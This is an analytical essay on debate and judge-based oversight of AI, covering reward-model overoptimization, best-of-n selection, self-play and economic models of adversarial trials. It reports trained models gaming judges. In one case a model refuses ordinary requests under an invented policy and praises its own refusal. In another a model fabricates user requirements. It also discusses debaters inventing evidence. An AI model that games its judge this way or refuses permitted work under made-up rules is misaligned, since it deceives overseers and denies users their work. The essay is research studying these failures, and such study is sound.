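Researchers saw quality rise and then fall under selection before they had a good explanation for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

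For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed the curve D(α − βD), where D is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain, αD, dominates at first, but the loss, βD², eventually overtakes it. They chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. D grows so slowly with n that this sixtyfold increase in candidates raised it by only about 30%.

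They also worked out what would happen if a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If half of the variation in scores came from noise, half of any gain in the reward model's score would be a gain in the gold score. The gold score would rise less than the reward model's score, but it would never fall. Since it did fall, they concluded that either the noise had a different form or something besides noise was involved.

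Heavy-tailed errors are one possible reason why optimizing an advocate might not make its answers better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as an answer's true value plus an independent error, and considers a developer who keeps only answers that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept answers returns to that of unselected answers if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. The average grows without limit if the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit. The paper also shows that a KL divergence penalty, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can get a very high average score by producing a few extremely overrated answers while otherwise behaving as before. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem.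 *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of tails, the winner's expected score grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n, which limits how inflated the score can get but doesn't make the winning answer true.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two real reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, and a search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores. One test on random text was ambiguous. If other reward models are similar, heavy tails are probably not the main reason that quality falls.

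The theorem behind the favorable case also requires the error to be independent of the truth, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this assumption. Two papers from 2026 show how much the assumption matters. Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both sets of scores are normal but the incorrect answers' scores are more spread out, best-of-n almost certainly selects an incorrect answer once n is large enough, even if correct answers score higher on average. Gui and colleagues reach the same conclusion and point out that selection can do worse than picking an answer at random.

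Yano and colleagues estimate that the best incorrect answer catches up at about exp(m²/2w²) candidates, where m is the correct answers' lead in average score and w is the difference between the two groups' standard deviations. If correct answers lead by 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, incorrect answers with a standard deviation of 1.25 catch up at about 3,000 candidates, and those with a standard deviation of 1.5 catch up at about 7. The estimate is rough, especially for so few candidates, but it suggests that a modest difference in spread can matter more than the exact shape of the tail.

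Such a difference is plausible for arguments. Someone defending a false answer can invent evidence, which may range from unconvincing to very convincing, while the evidence for the true answer stays the same. A developer forecasting the effect of best-of-n should therefore measure how widely the judge's scores vary for true and for false answers, as well as the difference between the two averages.

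How often this goes wrong in practice depends on the task. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public collections with 32 answers per question. Clear failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. With only 32 candidates per question, these collections provide little evidence about much heavier selection. In a separate test, they generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Selecting answers with one reward model caused no clear fall in correctness when the model was given both the problem and the answer. When it was given only the answer, correctness peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

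Gui and colleagues propose an audit that checks whether the highest-scoring answers are right less often than the average answer. The developer runs this check and chooses a maximum n on half of a set of labelled questions, then tests whether the limit helps on the other half. For a debate judge, the labels would have to come from questions that people can already answer.

### Training a model against a judge with no opponent

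Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common if the trick works on the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found they could predict which of a judge's errors a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed this kind of training over a long run. Their design resembles that of Gao and colleagues. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned in writing before scoring.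 The researchers then trained three small language models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, with no opponent. Kenton and colleagues include a similar single-player setup as a baseline for debate.

Training against judges that did not reason produced the familiar rise and fall in the gold judge's scores. Most of the trained models eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, but the gold judge's scores for all of them fell sharply by the end. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither larger judges nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented the fall.

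Training against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to go much better. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly, and never fell. But when the researchers read the answers of one of the trained models, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used the same strategy. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal high marks, and kept doing so after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

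In the noisy-convincingness model, this is a systematic error. The trick works on almost any request, so it adds to the trained model's persuasion skill across requests, regardless of the answer's quality. It also worked on other judges. On a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers to creative writing requests, the trained model, with only 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline system about 90% of the time. A second judge is therefore a weak check on the first if both make the same mistake. The shared mistake may have come partly from training, since the reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

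The usual test of a judge would not have predicted any of this, because ordinary answers reveal little about errors that appear only in answers nobody has written yet. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge's scores agreed with the gold judge's on ordinary answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Two of the reasoning judges scored almost exactly 86. Models trained against the one that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning earned high gold scores by the end, while the gold scores of models trained against the other collapsed. A larger judge that did not reason scored higher, at 88, but its models' gold scores collapsed too.

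Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compare two answers, as a debate judge does. For each request, the model wrote several answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the others that it beat. Much as before, gold scores collapsed when the model was trained against a judge that did not reason, while training against a reasoning judge led to high gold scores through deception. In some answers, the model now invented extra requirements, attributed them to the user, and met them, so that the other answer appeared to fall short. The judge could measure each answer against the other, but there was no rebuttal in which the model could point out that the user had never set those requirements.

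## What cancels and what remains when both debaters are equally skilled

Comparing two answers did not protect the judges in that experiment from invented requirements, because no opponent could object to them. Even without rebuttals, though, a comparison cancels persuasiveness that both sides have equally. The true answer wins with probability σ(d + skill gap + side bias). If both debaters have skill s, the skill gap is s − s = 0, so without side bias judge accuracy is σ(d) for any s. This result does not require Gumbel errors. It holds whenever the verdict depends only on the difference between the two totals, because adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged.

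With d = 1, raising a lone advocate's skill from 0 to 4 lowers the judge's accuracy from 62% to 51%, but raising both debaters' skill from 0 to 4 leaves it unchanged at 73%. A judge who hears a lone advocate has to set a threshold for how convincing the argument must be, while a debate judge can compare the two arguments with each other. If a model argues better about stories than about mathematics, two copies of it are still equally skilled on each subject, so the judge doesn't need a separate threshold for each subject or need to know that the model's skill varies.

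When both debaters are equally skilled, their skill cancels out of the verdict and everything else remains. The judge's errors are as large as before, so it still gets 27 verdicts in 100 wrong at d = 1 and 73 in 100 wrong at d = −1. The judge's preference for long arguments cancels if both debaters have learned to write at length, but its preference for simple explanations remains because it is part of d.

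Cancellation also can't explain why accuracy would rise as debaters improve. Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. both saw it rise in their debates, so something else must have caused the increase, perhaps a truth advantage that grew with skill.

### When both sides search for their best argument

Best-of-n is a harder test of the cancellation because it exploits the judge's errors instead of adding a fixed amount to each score. Suppose the debater arguing for the true answer draws n_true arguments and its opponent draws n_false. If all arguments for the same answer have equal merit and the judge adds no fresh noise, each side submits the argument that the judge overrates most.

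With Gumbel errors, keeping the best of n arguments raises a side's total by ln n on average and leaves the shape of its error unchanged. The true side's lead becomes d + ln n_true − ln n_false, which gives

odds that the true answer wins = (n_true / n_false) × e^d

If both sides draw 16 arguments, the ratio is 1 and accuracy at d = 1 is 73%, the same as without search. If only the false side draws 16, accuracy falls to about 15%.

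Two sides can draw the same number of arguments and still search unequally. Suppose both draw 16, but the true side's drafts are rewordings of only four arguments because the story contains only four passages worth quoting. If the judge makes the same error about every rewording of an argument, the true side has effectively searched four candidates to the false side's 16. The odds in the true side's favor are then 4/16 × e^d, and accuracy at d = 1 is 40%.

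With normal errors, the true side benefits when both sides search equally hard. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, with a standard deviation of 1 for each error and an average lead of d = 1 for the true side, accuracy is 76% when each side has one argument and 91% when each submits its best of 16. The search raises both sides' scores by about 1.8 on average, so the true side's average lead is still 1. But the highest of 16 normal errors has a standard deviation of only 0.54, so random variation is less likely to overturn that lead.

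With power-law errors, the best arguments vary more as the search widens. The table uses the same three error distributions as the earlier table for a lone advocate, each with standard deviation 1.28, and again sets d = 1. The normal column starts at 71% instead of 76% because these errors are larger.

| Arguments per side | Normal errors | Gumbel errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 73% | 77% |
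| 16 | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 73% | 51% |

When the judge has no fresh noise, splitting the candidates between two debaters does not change which argument wins, so these figures resemble the earlier ones. The winner is still the judge's favorite among all the arguments that either side drew, half of which are for the true answer. In the power-law column, the largest of 1,000 errors falls between about 6.8 and 11.5 only half of the time, so a lead of 1 matters little compared with the variation in the two sides' luck.

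Fresh noise limits how much search can improve accuracy. Suppose half of the variance in Thurstone's version is fresh noise and half is argument-level error. The debaters choose their arguments after many trial readings, but the judge gives its verdict after one. Accuracy then rises from 76% with one argument per side to about 81% with the best of 16, and further search cannot raise it above 84%.

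These calculations extend the model and are not published results. They also assume that the judge's errors have the same spread for true and false arguments. Under that assumption, exact cancellation is specific to Gumbel errors, so a developer who relies on it is guessing about the tails of the judge's error distribution.

### Skill gaps that average out to zero

The true and false sides can be equally skilled on average even if one debater is stronger in every debate. Suppose d = 1 and the stronger debater, whose skill is higher by 2, is equally likely to argue either side. The judge is right 95% of the time when the stronger debater has the true side and 27% of the time when it has the false side, so overall accuracy is 61%. Accuracy in an even match would be 73%, so the skill gap raises it by 22 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 46 in the second.

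Gaps of varying size have the same effect. If the skill gap is normally distributed with mean zero, accuracy at d = 1 is 70% when the standard deviation is 1, 65% when it is 2 (about 350 Elo points), and 59% when it is 4. Random gaps move accuracy towards 50% from either direction, so at d = −1 a standard deviation of 2 raises it from 27% to 35%.

Gaps in skill appear whenever the debaters are different people or different models, and also when a developer has the current model debate its older versions, which is otherwise a good way to detect cycles. Optimization can widen these gaps. If training doubles the skill of every debater in a varied group, it also doubles the gaps between them, and accuracy falls even though neither answer had better debaters on average.

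When the gap is a lasting difference between two debaters, they can swap answers and debate the question again. With d = 1 and a gap of 2, the true side's lead is 3 in one debate and −1 in the other, and the average is d. If the judge reports its confidence each time, the developer can recover d by averaging the log-odds. Averaging the two probabilities instead would give 61%, which understates how strongly the arguments favor the truth. The swap is less useful when the gap comes from luck, because a debater that happened to produce a poor draft in the first debate may produce a good one in the second.

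### What self-play guarantees

Self-play prevents lasting skill differences by using one model for both debaters. If the model argues each answer equally often from each position, then by symmetry its average skill gap is zero and its win rate against itself is exactly 50%, however bad the judge is.

Two copies of a model can still differ in a particular debate because each samples its own words. They can also differ when the roles are fixed, because a model that solves a problem as Alice and attacks the solution as Bob is practising two tasks and may learn one faster than the other. One answer may also be easier to argue for than the other, even when the debaters share weights. Any difference of that kind counts towards d, which may be negative or may change with training.

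Self-play also puts no limit on how persuasive the model becomes. At d = 1, adding 1 to one debater's skill raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points if it has the true side and by 23 points if it has the false side. These gains are the same whether both debaters start at skill 0 or skill 10, so the incentive to become more persuasive does not shrink. By contrast, a lone advocate with skill 4 already wins 98% of the time and has almost nothing more to gain.

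As skill rises, the model's win rate stays at 50% and judge accuracy stays at σ(d), so the developer cannot detect the increase from either figure. The added skill starts to matter when the model argues without an opponent. If the developer deploys a debater with a skill of 4 as an adviser, and its users judge as the judge did in the lone-advocate case, they will accept 97% of the false answers it argues for. A model that only states its answer has less opportunity to persuade.

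Irving and colleagues hoped that training would be stable once debaters approached an equilibrium, but they described how it might fail. The debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a copy that happens to try a lie. Shared weights make this possible, since an honest model debating itself gets no practice against liars. The formula with a fixed d cannot represent this failure, because the true side's disadvantage depends on how much it has practiced against liars.

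### Why an opponent may not change what a debater says

If each argument's score is independent of the argument on the other side, the formula gives no reason to expect a debater to argue more honestly against an opponent than alone. The debater's chance of winning rises with its own score, whatever its opponent has said, so its best choice is always the highest-scoring argument available, as it would be for a lone advocate.

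Suppose the debater on the false side can make an honest case that scores 0 or use a misleading quotation that scores 2. Against a true argument that scores 1, the honest case wins 27% of the time and the quotation wins 73%. If the true side finds an argument that scores 3, these figures fall to 5% and 27%. The stronger argument makes the judge more accurate, but the debater on the false side still does better with the misleading quotation. The opponent can change this only with a rebuttal that lowers the quotation's score.

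The same reasoning applies when debaters choose their own answers. In the dispute about the travelling family, suppose the best argument that they want money scores 2.5 and the best argument that they are missionaries scores 2. A debater who answers "money" beats one who answers "missionaries" 62% of the time. If both answer "money", each wins half the time, and switching to "missionaries" would reduce a debater's chance of winning to 38%. Both debaters therefore settle on the answer with the most convincing best argument, whether or not it is true.

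This can make the model's own answers much more accurate than the judge, or less accurate. Suppose d, measured between the best arguments for each answer, is 0.2 on 90 questions out of 100 and −3 on the other ten. When the debaters are assigned answers, the judge is right 50% of the time. A fully trained model that chooses its own answers is right on 90 questions, because it picks the answer with the advantage, however slight. In the earlier case, where d was 3 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half, the judge was right 61% of the time, but the model would be right on 50%.

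The size of d still affects how much training the debaters need. At d = 0.2, a debater whose opponent gives the true answer wins 50% of the time by agreeing and 45% of the time by giving the false answer. Learning from a difference that small takes many noisy verdicts.

### The same formula in the courtroom

Economists who study lawsuits have for decades used a very similar model, called a contest success function, which turns two rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. In the version that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study lobbying, a party that spends x against an opponent that spends y wins with probability x^λ / (x^λ + y^λ). The log-odds of winning are λ(ln x − ln y), so λ measures how much a difference in effort matters. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, derive the formula from a model of a court that compares two cases with the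 kind of random errors used here. In their model, each case's fit to the evidence replaces effort.

Tullock's formula contains effort but no truth. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, make a plaintiff's success depend on the defendant's true degree of fault as well as on both sides' efforts. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give the formula as

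plaintiff's success = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α)

where F is the defendant's fault, from 0 to 1, x and y are the plaintiff's and defendant's efforts, and α measures how decisive effort is. In log-odds, this is ln(F / (1 − F)) + α(ln x − ln y), a truth term plus a skill gap. If the efforts are equal, they drop out and the plaintiff's success is exactly F.

Hirshleifer and Osborne define justice as equality between the defendant's degree of fault and the plaintiff's degree of success, so by their standard equal effort produces a just result. This is reasonable when a defendant is 73% to blame for an accident and the plaintiff recovers 73% of the damages. The standard does not suit a debate between a right answer and a wrong one, where a judge with a 73% chance of picking the right answer still has a 27% chance of picking the wrong one.

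*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) contains the closest match to the debate formula. It models a court that starts with some belief about the defendant's guilt, sees one piece of evidence from each side, and updates by Bayes' rule. The amount of evidence a side produces depends on its spending and on whether it is in the right. In one version, the odds of the plaintiff winning are the product of three ratios, which represent the court's initial leaning, the truth, and the two sides' spending. Taking logarithms turns these into the side bias, the truth advantage and the skill gap.

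Skaperdas and Vaidya's court takes the evidence at face value, without considering how much it cost to produce. They point out that a party can therefore mislead the court by spending more, and that the bigger spender may be in the wrong. They expect the side with the truth to have the stronger evidence when spending is equal, but allow for exceptions, such as a person made ill by asbestos who may struggle to prove the cause. In the debate model, such a case would be a question with a negative d.

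Their court can also be unpredictable without being noisy. If it convicts whenever its belief in guilt passes a fixed threshold, the litigants are uncertain only about its initial leaning. If they knew that leaning, the side whose evidence was strong enough would win every time. A debater that has learned how a very consistent judge decides is in a similar position to a litigant who knows the court's leaning. Any positive d would then be enough for the truth to win every time between equally skilled debaters, but a liar whose advantage in skill exceeded d would always win.

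Tullock thought that adversarial trials were a poor way to find the truth. Zywicki's *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* quotes his example of an American case in which each party supplies 45% of the resources and the government supplies 10%. Since one of the parties is in the wrong, 45% of the resources go towards misleading the court. For a European trial, in which the judges investigate the case themselves, Tullock supposed that the government supplies 90% and the party in the wrong only 5%. He also argued that the two parties' spending cancels out, so the verdict is little better than a coin flip.

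The debate model supports only part of this argument. Equal spending does cancel, and if it has no effect on d, the court gains no accuracy from it. But the remaining accuracy is σ(d), which is 50% only when d is zero. Tullock counts the resources on each side without considering whether the same amount persuades more when spent in support of the truth. He acknowledged that his view of which courts were more accurate was not based on real data. Zywicki agrees that adversarial trials cost more, which leaves their accuracy as the main point in dispute.

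Other economists defended the adversarial trial. *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* (Ordover and Weitzman, 1977), a comment on Tullock's article of the same title, opens with a quotation that calls the opposing party indispensable because opposing claims are the easiest way for a judge to see the whole truth. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on an adversarial trial and can leave them very unequal. Self-play largely avoids that inequality. But litigants have a reason to stop because they pay for their own efforts, whereas a debater in training does not pay for its computing power, so the developer determines how far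 the contest escalates.

Noise can also affect what parties claim in a lawsuit. In the main example in Froeb and colleagues, both sides know all the evidence, and each proposes an explanation of it and the damages that follow from that explanation. The court awards the damages proposed by the side whose explanation seems to fit better. If the court makes no errors, both sides propose the best-fitting explanation, because a more modest and better-supported claim would beat any exaggeration. If the court is noisy, both sides exaggerate. In one example, the best-fitting damages are 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the plaintiff claims 0.507 and the defendant offers 0.253. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, and the average award is 0.362, a small bias in favor of the plaintiff, who has the weaker case.

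The litigants exaggerate because a bigger claim pays more if it wins. A debater that gets the same reward for winning with any answer has no such incentive, so noise alone gives it no reason to abandon the most convincing answer. A model with preferences about which answer the judge accepts would face the same tradeoff as the litigants, and might accept a lower chance of winning to promote the answer it prefers.

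If lying is costly, a debater's argument can also depend on whether it faces an opponent. Emons and Fluet model parties who testify before an arbiter and must pay to misrepresent the evidence. They find that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. The result that a debater makes the same argument with or without an opponent assumes that a misleading argument costs no more than an honest one.

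In an alternative formula from this literature, Osório and Luppi assume that part of each side's argument is weak and that the opponent can use this part for its own case. Suppose 90% of the true side's argument is solid and 60% of the false side's is. With equal effort, the true side wins 65% of the time. If the false side makes nine times the effort, the true side still wins 45% of the time, and no amount of effort by the false side can push this below 40%. Under the standard formula with α = 1, a true side that started at 65% would fall to 17% against nine times the effort, and would keep falling towards zero as that effort grew. If real judges behave more like Osório and Luppi's formula, a skill gap does less damage than the logistic curve predicts.

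A second model by Skaperdas and Vaidya is less reassuring. Each side either finds a piece of evidence or does not, and spending raises its chance of finding one. In the simplest case, a side's chance of winning is one half plus a fixed multiple of the difference between the two sides' chances of finding evidence. If the multiple is 0.4, and the true side finds evidence 60% of the time and the false side 20%, the court is right 66% of the time. If heavy spending by both sides raises those chances to 95% and 90%, the court is right only 52% of the time. The effects of the extra spending do not cancel, because the false side had more room to improve.

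## Checking whether the false side is easier to argue

In Skaperdas and Vaidya's example, extra spending by both sides made the court less accurate because the party in the wrong gained more from it. Training can likewise make a debate judge less accurate even when self-play keeps the two sides equally skilled, because self-play doesn't ensure that d stays positive or constant.

### How the truth can lose an even match

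The truth advantage may be negative from the start. If it stays negative, the judge is usually wrong however skilled the debaters become.

A truth advantage that starts out positive can also shrink as the debaters improve. Suppose that

d = 1 + ks

where s is the skill of both debaters and k is the change in d for each unit of skill. At s = 0, the judge is right 73% of the time. If k is 0.2, d reaches 1.8 at s = 4 and accuracy rises to 86%. If k is −0.3, d falls to −0.2 and accuracy drops to 45%.

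A small imbalance in learning is enough to produce the bad outcome. If each debater has separate ratings for true and false arguments, k = −0.3 means each unit of skill adds 0.85 to the true rating and 1.15 to the false one. Khan and colleagues' more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage on the correct side, which is consistent with a positive k.

False arguments may also vary more in how convincing they are, so searching for the best one raises the score more than it does for true arguments. Suppose d is 1 and both sides' scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for true arguments and 1.5 for false ones. Each side submits its highest-scoring argument, and the judge adds no fresh noise.

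| Arguments per side | Truth's average lead | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 16 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 64 | −0.17 | 43% |

The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. This adds 1.77 to the true side's score and 2.65 to the false side's, so the true side's lead falls from 1 to 0.12. The lead reaches zero at about 27 arguments per side, whereas Yano and colleagues' rough formula gives 7 for these spreads.

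With equal spreads, the same search made the judge more accurate. If true arguments had the larger spread, searching for the best of 16 would raise the lead to 1.88. These calculations extend the model and are not published results. To guess which case applies, a developer needs some idea of why false arguments might be easier to make.

### Inventing evidence

A debater on the false side can make things up. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them. Its defender points out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976 and that American regulators had prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973. The opponent replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist,"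 and claims that government research had found such aircraft unworkable.

The reply is logical if the judge accepts its premise. Its author could just as easily have invented a failed test flight or a damning report, and this freedom to invent evidence might give false arguments the wider spread.

Experiments on political persuasion offer some evidence that the false side can be easier to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the views of about 77,000 people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. But the more persuasive models also made more factual claims, so the number of claims may have persuaded people, rather than the inaccurate ones in particular. No opponent argued the other side, so the result applies more directly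 to a lone advocate than to a debate.

### What the judge already believes

A false answer is easier to defend if the judge already believes it. Carro and colleagues designed experiments to measure this effect. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were people without expertise in the subject, and the researchers kept 507 responses across five versions of the experiment.

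Before reading anything, each judge chose between two general views, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built one. About half started with the true view. The table shows how often judges picked the true statement before and after either a debate or questioning a single consultant.

| Protocol and starting view | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true view | 47 | 62% | 70% |
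| Debate, false view | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41% | 58% |
| Consultancy, true view | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy, false view | 32 | 38% | 34% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51% | 49% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant, though neither group's gain was significant on its own. After the debate, 21% of judges had switched from the false statement to the true one and only 4% had switched the other way. Consultancy did not make judges more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

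The debaters were copies of one model, and the researchers used both orders of the arguments, so the skill gap and side bias should be close to zero on average. This makes it possible to estimate d. If we treat the judge's starting view as a bias that helps the truth in one group and hurts it equally in the other, then d is the average of the two groups' log-odds, and the bias is half their difference.

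Before the debate, d was about −0.45, so the false statements were more plausible. Afterwards d was about 0.32, and the bias had fallen from 0.93 to 0.54. Each estimate of d has a margin of error of about 0.45, because the groups were small. But if the figures are roughly right, the bias was still larger than d after the debate, which is why judges who started with the false view were wrong more often than right. If 80% of judges started with the false view, overall accuracy after a debate would be about 50%.

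When the researchers asked about a related but different statement after the debate, 58% of judges chose the true one, which was not significantly better than guessing. Among judges who had read a debate about the statement in question, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Discussing the debate in small groups hardly changed judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and combining the votes of three judges gave 62.5%.

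The experiment is a limited test of d because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. Also, nobody had trained the debaters to persuade these judges, so the results describe d at one level of skill and give no information about k.

AI judges had less to gain because they already knew many of the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 85% of the time before a debate and 79% afterwards. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

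Much of Gemma's error came from a bias toward whichever argument appeared first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true argument came first and 27% when it came second. Averaging the log-odds gives a d of about −0.1 and a side bias of 0.9. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a similar bias, with accuracies of 83% and 42%, but its d was about 0.65. Whether the same debates favor the truth can therefore depend on the judge.

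The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general view. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards its assigned view. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true view and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. With the false view, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved a little, from 4% to 20%. The researchers had also told these judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

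Some of the instructed judges then discussed the debate in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. Judges in the minority switched sides more often if they had started with the true answer. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with the true answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those with the false answer switched to the true one. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive, all else being equal.

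This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference was not significant in their main test of three-judge panels, and it reversed in panels that mixed models. In mixed groups of three, 18.7% abandoned the truth and 25.8% adopted it. They also acknowledge that judges may have held more firmly to the false view they were given. The rates were similar in the human discussion groups, where 5.5% of judges switched to the false statement and 4.7% to the true one.

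### Simple falsehoods and complicated truths

Carro and colleagues matched their true and false statements for length and detail, so their results don't show what happens when the truth takes longer to explain. Kovařík and Carey (2019) study this problem mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their "feature debates", the world is a long list of facts, and each debater can make N arguments, each revealing the true value of one fact. The judge knows beforehand how likely each fact is and updates perfectly. A debater scores higher the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief, relative to its opponent's answer, so the best answer is whatever the judge will end up believing.

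Their main result is that this answer is true whenever it depends on at most N facts, because either debater could then reveal every relevant fact alone and the other could not stop it. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the judge's final belief can be completely wrong.

Suppose a statement is true only if ten separate facts all hold, and the judge gives each a 50% chance. The statement is in fact true. The judge first gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, and each fact the honest debater reveals doubles that probability. It is only 3% after five facts, 50% after nine and 100% after ten. The opponent never has to lie and can raise irrelevant facts until time runs out.

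An opponent can also waste the honest debater's time. In one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, revealing one fact raises an apparently fatal problem, and the honest debater has to reveal another to show that the problem has been solved. In a harsher version, each such problem takes several arguments to answer. An impatient judge may stop listening before the honest debater finishes explaining.

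Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence. The judge's log-odds for one side are then its starting log-odds, plus the total strength of that side's arguments, minus the total strength of the other side's. Each debater uses its strongest arguments. Suppose the judge starts neutral, the true side has arguments of strength 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the false side has only two, of strength 1.5 and 0.2.

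| Arguments per side | Truth's lead in log-odds | Judge's belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 79% |

Here the false answer has one striking argument and little else, while the true answer has many modest ones. d is negative if the judge reads only one argument from each side, but it becomes positive once each side can make three. A measured d therefore depends on the length of the debate as well as on the question and the judge.

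Some questions don't need all the facts, and Kovařík and Carey also consider questions where each successive fact matters at most half as much as the one before and each argument reveals only part of a fact. Sixteen arguments per side keep the error below 1/16 if the answer lies on a scale from 0 to 1 and the facts together can change it by at most 1. These results assume perfectly rational judges and debaters who cannot lie, so a false answer can win here even when nobody invents a fact and the judge isn't gullible.

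### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A long argument can contain a flaw that even the debater trying to refute it cannot find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is mistaken, and the dishonest debater may not know which step it is either.

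Suppose, for example, that a very large number is the product of two primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Fast tests can show that the claim is false without finding a divisor, but finding one may take more computing power than anyone has. The dishonest debater splits the possible values of the smaller divisor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false, so if the honest debater has to choose one to challenge, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly. The debate will almost certainly move into a range that has no divisor, and the judge will see the challenge fail.

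This could make k negative, because a more capable debater can build longer arguments with better-hidden flaws. The experiments described so far are poor tests of the problem, since debates about short stories or single facts rarely depend on a thousand steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of naming a flaw. In the arithmetic example, the estimator can give every range a 99.9% chance of being empty, which is consistent with one of them being occupied. The prover then has to pick a probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues from there.

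They prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this game using about as much computing power as its opponent. The most important assumption is stability, which means the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The argument about divisors fails this test because raising each probability from 99.9% to 100% reverses the conclusion. Even if the number really were prime, an honest prover would have to find a more stable argument.

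### Evidence that the judge can check

One advantage of arguing for the truth is that true claims survive checking. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their feature debates for this reason. Their judge can verify only one fact per debate, but that is enough to deter lying if the opponent points out the lie and the judge checks that fact and penalizes the liar. In the noisy-convincingness model, checkable evidence removes the most convincing fabrications. False arguments then vary less in how convincing they are, so the false side gains less from searching for a convincing one.

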